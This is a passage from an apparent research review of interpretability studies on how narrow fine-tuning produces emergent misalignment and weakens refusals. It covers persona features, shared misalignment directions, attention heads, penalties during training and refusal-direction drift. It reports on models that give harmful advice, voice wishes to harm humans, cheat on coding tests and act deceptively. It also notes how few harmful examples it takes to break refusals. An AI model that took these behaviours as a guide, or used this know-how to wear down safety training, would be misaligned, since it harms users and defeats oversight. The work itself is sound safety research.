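The toxic persona feature does not account for all of the misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports that subtracting the feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in the model trained on bad legal information. Adding it to GPT-4o produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's mix of bad behavior, so "a general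 misalignment feature" is shorthand for a small group of related features.

The toxic persona feature's rise after fine-tuning also perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wang and colleagues had selected features by how much they rose in nine of those misaligned models. The feature's early warnings are better evidence that it can detect misalignment. When the researchers mixed bad examples into good ones, the feature rose substantially at 5% bad data, while measurable misalignment appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also rose in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others.

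Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code, so the health data seems to have suppressed the broad misalignment but left more of the insecure coding in place. Repair should need little data if training only has to turn a feature back down. But as with refusals, quick repair does not by itself show what survived fine-tuning.

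Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. In OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature that weakened most is normally most active on the marker that opens an assistant's reply. Steering it back up brought every misaligned model below 1% misalignment, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the weakened features could restore good behavior when steered up, but turning them down in the original GPT-4o produced little misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, and the persona features as the active drivers of misalignment.

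The main result has since held up in smaller open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared fine-tunes on harmful and harmless data from the same domain in four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, to exclude features that change merely because the model was trained on a lot of medical text. They picked 126 features whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or similar behavior, and 25 of them caused misalignment when added to an aligned model. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a feature for "uncensored" or evil assistants raised misalignment to 62%, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Random features from the same pool of strongly shifted features caused almost no misalignment.

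However, the features whose activation rose most were not the ones that steered the model best. Ranking features by activation change therefore only identifies candidates, and steering is needed to show which of them affect the model's behavior.

### Evidence from before the fine-tuning

These studies describe the fine-tuned model using features learned without that model. As Vetter and colleagues acknowledge, this method can only show existing features getting stronger or weaker. It would miss a feature that fine-tuning created, so the finding that existing features grew stronger is partly a result of the method.

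*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides a stronger test because it fixes the directions before any misaligned model exists. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflects the model's representation of the speaker. Answers from four unrelated domains gave similar sets of directions, with an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical and random sets would score below 0.001.

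Adding these directions to the original model made it give misaligned answers, and adding them more strongly increased the share of such answers, up to 45.4%. Removing the directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning on harmful data lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing them only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment. The directions therefore seem necessary for the model to become misaligned in this way, but other mechanisms may also contribute to misalignment once the model has been fine-tuned.

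A serious complication is that the model trained without these directions also failed to learn the narrow task, with its adherence falling from 0.90 to 0. Removing the directions may have taken away the model's ability to portray any bad character, including the bad adviser in the training data. The two scores also come from the same alignment rating, so this experiment cannot show whether this happened.

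The directions came from a chat model, so either pretraining or later alignment training could have created them. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, address this by moving a persona direction from one Qwen2.5-32B model into another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time. The effect is small, but it suggests that pretraining is enough for later layers to respond to the direction. They also found that whether fine-tuning uses the direction depends on the method.

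The original model may also influence which questions get bad answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning and used them to predict how harmful the answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in harmfulness across questions. This correlation could have a cause other than a persona, since some questions leave more room for a harmful answer than others, such as a question about explosives compared with one about gardening.

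### A direction that separate fine-tunes share

If narrow fine-tuning strengthens a general misalignment feature, different narrow datasets should strengthen the same feature. Testing this required models that were misaligned but still coherent, which the insecure-code data often failed to produce. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues built such models with three new datasets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of that work, the misalignment appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Models with 14 billion parameters reached 40% misalignment while 99% of their answers stayed coherent.

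Turner and colleagues also produced misalignment with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which can only add multiples of one vector $b$ to the residual stream. The model's answers included sexism, get-rich-quick crimes and plans for AI rule. One vector can hardly contain all of that, so the rest of the network must supply it. This is perhaps the simplest argument for amplification.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), looked for a shared direction in Qwen2.5-14B models trained on these datasets. They collected aligned and misaligned answers, averaged the activations over all answer tokens, and subtracted one average from the other at each layer $\ell$:

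$$v_\ell = \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{misaligned answers}) - \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{aligned answers}).$$

Adding $v_\ell$ at a single middle layer made the original chat model misaligned in up to 50% of its answers. The chat model had not been trained on the bad medical advice, so its later layers must already have responded to this direction. Removing the direction from a misaligned model meant replacing each activation $h$ with $h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1. In a medical model with nine rank-1 adapters, removing one layer's direction throughout the network cut misalignment from 11.25% to 1%.

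Soligo and colleagues also removed the medical model's direction from a second model, trained on extreme sports with 336 much larger adapters, and misalignment fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. Misalignment in the two models therefore depended on largely the same direction, even though they were trained separately on unrelated topics.

The rank-1 adapter complicates this view. Its vector $b$ and the shared direction at the same layer both cause misalignment, yet their cosine similarity is only 0.04, so they are nearly perpendicular. For comparison, two random vectors in the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014 in magnitude.

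Soligo and colleagues offer two explanations, with some evidence for each. The vectors may share a small useful component along with a lot of noise. Removing the shared direction from $b$ lowered misalignment by 30%, so $b$ contains some of that direction, but removing it from the residual stream at that layer lowered misalignment by 76%. The vectors may also be different but have similar effects on later activations. When the researchers steered with each vector separately, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of 0.42. A search for one fixed direction at one layer could therefore miss a fine-tune that produces the same later state through a different direction.

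In the nine-adapter medical model, six adapters seemed to carry general misalignment and two seemed specific to medicine. When the researchers amplified the two medical adapters and reversed the six general ones, 30% of answers included medical content, although none of the questions mentioned medicine, and misalignment fell to 13%. It was 52% when they amplified only the six general adapters.

### Why the broad lesson may be easier to learn

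A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could fit that data by learning to be harmful only about medicine or by learning to be harmful in general. Soligo and colleagues compared these two solutions in a 2026 paper. According to a summary by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, the general solution was much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, an efficient solution lowers the training loss with a small change to the model, and a stable one keeps the loss low when something disturbs the weights.

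Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that fit the training data at least as well as another run but behaved clearly better elsewhere, and found none. This is consistent with the claim that the narrow solution is hard to reach, though they varied only the schedule and used only one dataset.

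One possible reason is that models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the features' directions must overlap. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that strengthening one feature therefore also strengthens its neighbors, in proportion to their similarity.

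A simplified version of the argument takes two lines. Let $t$ be the direction of the feature that training rewards and $m$ the direction of a harmful feature, both of length 1. If the loss depends on the activation $h$ only through $t \cdot h$, its gradient with respect to $h$ points along $t$, and a training step moves the activation by $\Delta h = \varepsilon t$. The harmful feature then changes by

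$$\Delta(m \cdot h) = \varepsilon\,(m \cdot t),$$

which is the size of the step times the cosine between the two directions.

Suppose $t = (1, 0)$ stands for bad medical advice and $m = (0.6, 0.8)$ for malice. A step of length 1 along $t$ raises bad advice by 1 and malice by 0.6, even though the training data contained no malice. A feature whose cosine with $t$ was 0.1 would rise by 0.1. A narrow solution would move along $(0.8, -0.6)$ instead, which leaves malice unchanged because $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. But a step of length 1 in that direction raises bad advice by only 0.8, so the same gain takes a step 25% longer. In this toy case, the narrow solution is less efficient because the two features overlap.

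Minegishi and colleagues tested the idea in five models from the Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss families. Features tied to datasets that cause misalignment were closer to harmful features than those tied to datasets that do not. Filtering out the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, more than random removal or filtering by a language model judge did. Still, most of the misalignment remained, and closeness does not prove that geometry is the cause. Features for bad advice and for malice may be close because the two often occur together in text, and the persona account would then predict the same pattern.

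The two accounts differ on why the malice feature grows. According to Wang and colleagues, a persona grows because it helps the model predict the bad answers. In the superposition account, the feature can grow without helping, as a side effect of strengthening a neighboring feature. Preventing the malice feature from growing should therefore hurt performance on the narrow task under the first account, but not necessarily under the second.

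### Attention heads in common

Two fine-tuned models can share a direction but produce it differently. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on the medical, financial and sports data. They focused on attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer.

They computed a misalignment direction for each model from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. Then they copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations toward the direction at a later layer. Out of 368 heads, three ranked in the top five by this measure in all three models. If the top fives were independent random draws, we would expect about 0.001 heads to be common to all three. The draws are not independent,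 since the models share their original weights and the same answer pairs, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

Next, Haseeb and Tahir reset the top five heads in each model as it wrote its answers, replacing the heads' outputs with those of the original model. As a control, they reset ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After resetting the top five heads | After resetting random heads (average) |
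|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In every model, resetting the top five heads reduced misalignment more than resetting any of the ten random sets, without making the answers less coherent. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable across models. Copying their outputs from one fine-tuned model to another recovered between 59% and 119% of their original effect on which prepared answers the model preferred.

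These rates come from only nine prompts with 16 answers each, so one unusual prompt could shift them noticeably. The medical model also wrote all the answer pairs used to find the heads and test the transfers, which might have favored that model. Resetting the heads still worked least well there, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 20.2 points for its advantage over resetting random heads. All three models come from one original model, and Haseeb and Tahir did not repeat the training with other random seeds.

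The result supports amplification only indirectly. A head's output can change because its own weights changed or because its input from earlier layers changed, and resetting the output undoes both effects. The experiment therefore shows that the misalignment depends on these heads' changed outputs, but not that the heads had a similar function before fine-tuning.

### Blocking the features during training

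If a few features drive emergent misalignment, keeping them from growing should prevent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Using steering tests much like those of Wang and colleagues, they chose 20 features at layer 20 of 32 and added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss. For a feature $k$ that normally rises in misaligned models, the penalty is

$$\lambda \max\!\left(0,\; z_k^{\text{tuned}} - z_k^{\text{original}}\right)^2,$$

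where $z_k$ is the feature's activation and $\lambda$ sets the strength. It costs nothing unless the feature rises above its original level. Features that normally fall get the same penalty in reverse.

Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice made 40% of answers to unrelated prompts misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features, which were found using only the financial data, also reduced misalignment from training on other topics. Across six domains, an intermediate penalty cut misalignment by an average of 93% and success at the narrow task by only about 4%. Penalizing random features did not have this effect.

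The small loss on the narrow task favors the superposition account, because the models could learn to give bad advice without strengthening these features. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by contrast, removing the persona directions also eliminated the narrow behavior. However, the methods differ a lot, because a penalty on growth leaves the features at their original level, where the model can still use them, while that experiment removed its directions entirely.

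When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. This is the most important result against a simple version of the amplification view, because it shows that a model can become misaligned without strengthening the features supposedly responsible.

They considered three explanations. The features might have changed meaning, so that the penalty no longer targeted misalignment. The layers after layer 20, which the penalty did not constrain, might have learned to produce misaligned answers on their own. Or the earlier layers might have learned to use other directions at layer 20 with the same effect.

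The evidence mostly suggests that misalignment returned through other directions at layer 20. It still returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the later layers, so changes in those layers were not necessary for its return. Copying the original model's layer-20 activations into the misaligned model for each generated token eliminated the misalignment, which places its source at or before that layer. A new search found other features at layer 20 that could steer the model toward misalignment, and blocking these together with the original 20 features kept misalignment consistently lower.

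A change of meaning is harder to rule out. Ustaomeroglu and Qu note that after the longer training, the SAE still reconstructed the activations well, which is evidence against a wholesale reorganization. But reconstruction quality, like CKA, could stay high even if a single important direction changed.

Other attempts to block persona directions have had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that misalignment did not return in a second epoch when it removed its persona directions completely, though a second epoch is a fairly short test. It also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the steering.

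Amplification could still be right in general even though misalignment returned. The replacement features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu found come from the same dictionary as the first 20, so the model may have strengthened other features it already had. But the result refutes the idea that one small, fixed set of features is indispensable to misalignment. A developer who blocks such a set should expect only to delay misalignment and should keep testing the model's behavior as training continues.

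### Whether amplification counts as restructuring

Restructuring means a change in what a model's internal states encode or in how they are arranged. Pure amplification changes the activations as well as the output, but it is not restructuring, because each direction keeps its meaning and later layers respond to it as before. In the three-number example, raising helpfulness from 1 to 3 changed one value but not the layout. A monitor built on the original model's toxic persona feature would therefore still work after pure amplification, and would give a stronger signal.

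Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may link the assistant to a persona formed in pretraining. Their evidence is that fine-tuning on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents produced it in up to 10.8% of answers. The pairs may have had this effect because they presented the content as an assistant's reply, although Vetter and colleagues could not separate the effect of the format from that of the machine-written style.

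If this view is right, an ordinary question that activated the helpful assistant persona before fine-tuning activates a villain persona afterward. The model already had both personas, and fine-tuning changed only which one the question is connected to. This is closer to rerouting than to restructuring, except that the changed connection comes before the persona feature instead of between the feature and the output.

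*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to tell characters apart and to play each one consistently, which would clearly be restructuring. It tests this by having versions of four large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing different characters. This test measures only behavior, and a strongly amplified persona that appears in every role could also make the characters' answers more alike. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to check whether the fine-tuned model still represents the characters separately even when its answers no longer distinguish them.

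## The view that fine-tuning damages the safety representations themselves

The rerouting and amplification views both assume that a model's safety representations survive fine-tuning. On the damage view, fine-tuning either erodes them (loss in the three-number example) or moves them to directions that later layers don't use (rotation).

### A return to the base model

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) applies this view to emergent misalignment. He argues that training on insecure code erodes the instruction tuning that made the base model a well-behaved assistant, so the base model's behavior returns. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruct model, and the instruct model after fine-tuning on insecure code.

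He first measured the probability each version assigned to an answer in which the assistant, asked what it wants, says it wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The instruct model assigned this answer a much lower probability than the other two, which gave it similar probabilities. To continue "I wish I could", the instruct model favored words such as "help", while the other two spread their predictions over more words, including "control" and "erase".

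Giordani's averages over larger datasets weaken this evidence. The table shows the average log-probability each version assigned to 400 answers from each dataset. Numbers closer to zero mean the version rated the answers as more likely.

| Answers | Base | Instruct | Insecure-code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | −49.7 | −105.4 | −18.3 |
| Toxic answers | −171.2 | −235.3 | −164.7 |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | −43.1 | −77.5 | −33.9 |
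| Ordinary code (Code Alpaca) | −57.8 | −91.1 | −39.3 |

The instruct model assigned truthful answers a lower probability than the base model did, and the proportional drop was larger than for toxic answers. Giordani acknowledges that the pattern is the same for harmful and harmless data. This is probably because an instruct model concentrates its predictions on its own typical wording, which makes almost any text from another source less likely. The similarity between the base and insecure-code models may therefore have little to do with harm.

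Giordani's main internal evidence is an "alignment direction". He ran the base and instruct models on the insecure-code examples, recorded the activations over the first 64 tokens of each answer, and subtracted the averages at each layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \text{mean}(h_\ell^{\text{instruct}}) - \text{mean}(h_\ell^{\text{base}}).$$

He then measured how far each model's activations lay along $v_\ell$. The insecure-code model stayed close to the instruct model in the early layers, but from about layer 30 of 64 it moved toward the base model.

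Projection onto $v_\ell$ can misstate how much safety a model has lost, because $v_\ell$ contains everything that instruction tuning changed, including the chat format and the habit of explaining an answer. Suppose instruction tuning moved a model from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, where the first number is safety and the second is style, so $v = (1, 3)$. If we score any model $x$ by $x \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert^2$, the base model scores 0 and the instruct model scores 1. A model at $(0, 3)$, which has lost all its safety, scores 0.9, while a model at $(1, 2)$, which has lost only some style, scores 0.7 and so appears three times as eroded.

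The drift may well reflect a change of style, because the insecure-code dataset trains a chat assistant to answer with bare code. Giordani found the same drift after fine-tuning on ordinary code or truthful answers. He takes this as a sign that the erosion is general, but a change of style would also produce this result. The missing control is a model fine-tuned on secure code, which did not become broadly misaligned in the original experiment. If its activations drift just as far toward the base model, the drift cannot explain the misalignment.

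To explain why fine-tuning on insecure code affects a model's behavior on other topics, Giordani looked for a direction that different kinds of harmful text share. He subtracted the base model's final-layer activations from the instruct model's, once for insecure code and once for toxic answers, and used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the main directions of difference. The top direction for toxic answers closely matched the second direction for insecure code. This calculation doesn't use the fine-tuned model, so it cannot show that fine-tuning weakened the shared direction.

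When Giordani replaced the toxic answers with refusals of the same requests, the match was strongly negative, which he counts as further support. But the sign of an SVD direction is arbitrary, so a strongly negative match indicates as much overlap as a strongly positive one. Refusals seem to share the direction too, and the direction may just reflect how instruction tuning changed chat in general.

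In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse became about as misaligned after fine-tuning as the ordinary version. This is also evidence against the erosion hypothesis, but it isn't decisive, because the version without refusal training still had other assistant training to lose. A better test would be to ask the base model the misalignment questions in an assistant's format. If it rarely gives misaligned answers, a return to the base model's behavior cannot fully explain the misalignment.

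### A refusal direction that moves

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) examined refusal specifically, rather than everything instruction tuning changed. It recomputed the refusal direction of three models at several points during instruction fine-tuning. In all three, the direction rotated steadily away from the original, with the largest change in the first epoch.

Even after fine-tuning moves a model's refusal direction, restoring the original direction may still work. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) tested this in a version of Llama-2-7b-chat fine-tuned on medical data, by writing the original model's refusal direction into the weights of the layer where the refusal direction now appeared. The success score of GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that breaks refusals, fell from 31 to 4, so later layers must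 still have responded to the original direction.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, make the most detailed case for damage. They describe refusal with a small set of directions instead of one. All combinations of these directions with non-negative weights form a "refusal cone". They fine-tuned models on only 10 harmful examples and tracked four quantities:

- alignment, the cosine between a harmful prompt's activation and its projection onto the original refusal directions
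- magnitude, the length of that projection relative to its original length
- cone drift, which is 0 if the refusal directions recomputed after training span the same space as before
- interference, the share of the training-driven change in activations that falls within the original refusal directions

The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. RefusalGuard is their defense, which penalizes changes along the original refusal directions during training.

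| Measure | Before training | After standard training | After training with RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Magnitude | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Cone drift | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Attack success | 7% | 41% | 12% |

The "standard" training here is ReFT, which freezes all the model's weights and trains small modules that edit the activations directly. Because the weights are frozen, a later layer responds to any given activation exactly as before, so refusals can disappear only if the activations change. ReFT therefore rules out strict rerouting by design, whatever the measurements show. Asif and Amiri plot similar trends for LoRA, but the detailed figures come from ReFT.

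The defense is fairly good causal evidence that, within ReFT, changes along the refusal directions caused much of the lost refusal. It restricted only those changes, and most of the rise in attack success disappeared, while the score on ordinary tasks fell only from 0.781 to 0.772.

An alignment of 0.91 means that the refusal directions contained $0.91^2$, or about 83%, of the activation's squared length, because the cosine between a vector and its projection equals the projection's length divided by the vector's. The cone seems to have had four directions, in a model with 4,096 dimensions. That is a surprisingly large share for something as specific as refusal, so the cone probably also captures something common to most prompts. Repeating the measurement on harmless prompts would show whether the decline is specific to harmful ones.

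The LoRA results also suggest that the model still recognized harm. After training on the 10 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to between 69% and 75% of requests on three benchmarks. Yet it scored about 0.89 out of 1 on a measure of whether its answers showed awareness that the request was harmful. A model that had lost its representation of harm would be unlikely to score that high.

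### Guard models that stop separating harm

Guard models are used only to check requests for harmful content before they reach another model. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (presented at an AAAI symposium in 2026). They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision.

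They measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts at the last layer. They also calculated a Fisher score, which divides that distance by the spread within each group and is different from Fisher information. Finally, they used CKA to compare the overall arrangement of activations with the original.

| | Granite Guardian | LlamaGuard-3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
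| Refusals | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Distance between groups | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
| Fisher score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| CKA with original | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.83 |

In Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, the separation disappeared completely. Hossain and colleagues suggest that guard models concentrate safety in a few directions, which makes them efficient but fragile. They found that 77% of the change in Granite Guardian's activations fell within the 32 directions they selected as relevant to safety. But they chose those directions mainly by how much the activations vary along them, so almost any large change would show up there.

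Granite Guardian's collapse looks like a breakdown of the whole model. The fine-tuned version gave incoherent, off-topic answers to all 20 test prompts, and its activations had no detectable similarity to the original's. A model that produces nearly the same activation for every prompt cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or French from English. Testing whether the fine-tuned model still distinguished a property unrelated to safety, such as language, would show whether the damage was specific to safety.

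The other two models fit the damage view less well. LlamaGuard-3 refused more often after fine-tuning, even though its separation shrank. The increase in refusals may mean little, because Hossain and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, and the original LlamaGuard-3's responses matched neither the refusal nor the compliance keywords on 90% of prompts. Keyword counts suit a guard model poorly because it normally outputs a classification.

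WildGuard refused less often, although its Fisher score rose slightly. In a larger test on four benchmarks, its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to a disruption in how the model decides from its safety representation, which is essentially rerouting. So the same kind of training on the same dataset produced a total collapse in one guard model and a result close to the opposite view's prediction in another.

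### Whether there is a separate safety structure to damage

People who claim that fine-tuning damages safety representations usually assume that some part of the model is specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models and found that the directions important for safety were also important for general ability.

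They began with the change in weights that turned a base model into an aligned one, $\Delta_A = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$. For each weight matrix, SVD gave a list of directions ordered by how much of this change they accounted for. They collected the top $k$ directions in a matrix $U_k$. Then they fine-tuned all the weights of the aligned model, either on math problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change $\Delta_T$ that lay within those directions:

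$$W = W_{\text{aligned}} + U_k U_k^\top \Delta_T.$$

If the directions were specific to safety, this filter should keep most of the harm from the harmful training but little of the benefit from the math training. In most of the models, it kept more of both than random directions did. With half of the possible directions, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 55% on a math benchmark, compared with 53% for random directions. Its harmfulness after harmful training was 1.92 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.74 to 1.78 for random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are the directions in which any training has the largest effect.

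Llama-2 7B fits this conclusion less well, because the alignment directions mattered much more for harmfulness than for math. Harmfulness rose from 1.74 to 2.34 with the top quarter of directions but only to 1.91 with random directions, so the increase was more than three times as large. Math accuracy rose from 20% to 24% with the top quarter and to 23% with random directions.

In a second test, Ponkshe and colleagues examined whether a developer could filter harm out. They fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful data, then removed the alignment directions from the resulting change. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. Removing these directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, without lowering harmfulness any faster.

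They also compared the main directions of the weight changes from different kinds of training. The changes from harmful training overlapped more with those from math training than with those from alignment training. They take this as evidence against a safety subspace, because harmful training should reverse alignment within such a subspace. But harmful training might break refusals at a different step of the computation than the one safety training changed. The overlap would then be low even if both steps were specific to safety.

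In their last test, Ponkshe and colleagues examined activations instead of weights, using 5,000 math prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. They compared the directions along which each set's activations varied most. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the math set. They infer that models have no separate region for harmful content.

This inference is too strong, because two groups can vary in the same directions and still be easy to separate. For example, if harmless prompts lie along a horizontal line at height 0 and harmful prompts lie along a parallel line at height 1, their main directions of variation are identical, but a probe that measures height separates them perfectly. Cao and colleagues found nearly perfect separation with linear probes, which this test could not have detected because it compares only the directions of variation.

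Other studies of weights have had mixed results. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tested whether safety regions identified from different datasets converge, and concluded that safety is unlikely to have a consistently identifiable region. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) added the weight changes of an "uncensored" model to strongly aligned models, then filtered out the part of those changes that overlapped with a safety subspace. This restored safety to its original level with no loss of math ability. However, the makers of uncensored models deliberately remove refusals, so the harmful change was probably more concentrated than in ordinary fine-tuning.

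The training method may also affect how entangled safety is with other abilities. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that training on refusals with LoRA made models much safer with little effect on general performance, while training all the weights on safety data alone could severely degrade general performance. Ponkshe and colleagues trained all the weights, so they may have seen more entanglement than they would have with LoRA.

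If Ponkshe and colleagues are right, no part of the model is reserved for safety, but "damage to safety structure" can still be defined by function. A model has lost its representation of harm if even a refitted probe can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a particular model can have directions that control refusal, but they reject the stronger idea of a stable safety subspace that developers can edit without affecting anything else.

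Their results do make drift harder to interpret. If the same directions serve safety and general ability, learning almost any task will move activations along them. Showing damage to safety therefore requires a comparison with properties unrelated to safety. Cao and colleagues made this comparison by fitting a second probe on the original models to detect whether a request was long or short. They then measured how much of the original separation each probe still detected after fine-tuning, at the last formatting token before the answer.

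| Fine-tuned models | Harmfulness probe | Length probe |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals weakened | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Refusals kept | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Fine-tuning disturbed this position in general, since even the length probe lost accuracy. But the harmfulness probe lost more accuracy than the length probe where refusals weakened, and less where they survived. This pattern is better evidence of harm-specific damage than drift alone would be.

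A large change to the weights also does not seem to be enough on its own to make a model less safe. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compared a fine-tuned multilingual model with versions whose weights had been changed randomly by the same amount. Fine-tuning raised the measured rate of harmful answers in Korean by 14.1 points, while the random changes had no detectable effect. Scaled down to a quarter of its size, the fine-tuning change still raised the rate by 4 points, with no detectable loss of performance on the model's own task. Safety can therefore decline without general damage to the model.

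### When damage and survival are compatible

Part of the conflict with the rerouting view disappears if the surviving harm representation predates safety training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that harmful and harmless prompts remain separable after fine-tuning on harmful data, although the original threshold between them often fails. They also found that base models without safety training separate the prompts almost as well. A model could therefore lose everything that safety training added, and a probe at the end of the request could still detect harm. Such a probe cannot rule out erosion in Giordani's sense, which is compatible with an intact harm representation.

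The damage is easier to see at token positions closer to the answer. In Cao and colleagues' models with weakened refusals, the original probe and threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the last formatting token, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. After 25 of 200 training steps, the probe at the last formatting token had already lost half of its separation, but harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. The probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones there, so the signal had weakened but not disappeared. Guo and colleagues' finding that a refusal signal survived is consistent with this.

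It is less clear how much the damage depends on whether the training data are harmful. Asif and Amiri also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on harmless math problems and medical questions, and attack success reached 33% to 39%. Cao and colleagues trained the same model on the same two kinds of data, also with LoRA, and it complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. The two teams used different benchmarks and probably different training settings. Until someone explains this gap in behavior, comparing the teams' internal measurements will not show what harmless data do to the model's representations.

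The number of weights that training can change has a clearer effect. When Cao and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on instruction data, it complied with 54% to 84% of harmful requests, compared with 34% to 59% for the LoRA versions with weakened refusals. The original probe kept 0.23 to 0.26 of its separation at the last formatting token, compared with 0.27 to 0.34 after LoRA. At the end of the request, it kept 0.98 to 1.05. Full fine-tuning therefore did more damage than LoRA just before the answer, but it left the earlier representation of harm intact.

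## The view that the reported changes are artefacts of data and measurement

Proponents of the rerouting, amplification and damage views accept the published effects as real but disagree about their cause. Sceptics argue that some of these effects come from incidental features of the training data, such as answer length, or from the way researchers score a model's behaviour. Most of this criticism concerns emergent misalignment, because the evidence for it consists of open-ended answers, which are harder to score than refusals.

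### Fast realignment and the length of answers

Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to repair their misaligned model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a model becomes misaligned and recovers. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky answers to 6,000 financial questions, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky ones again. During training, they had the model answer eight harmless questions 50 times each, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers.

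Misalignment rose sharply in the first round of risky training. Training on about 40 safe examples then lowered it, and a second round of risky training did not raise it again, so the model seemed to have become immune. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the safe answers about as long as the risky ones, the second round made the model misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

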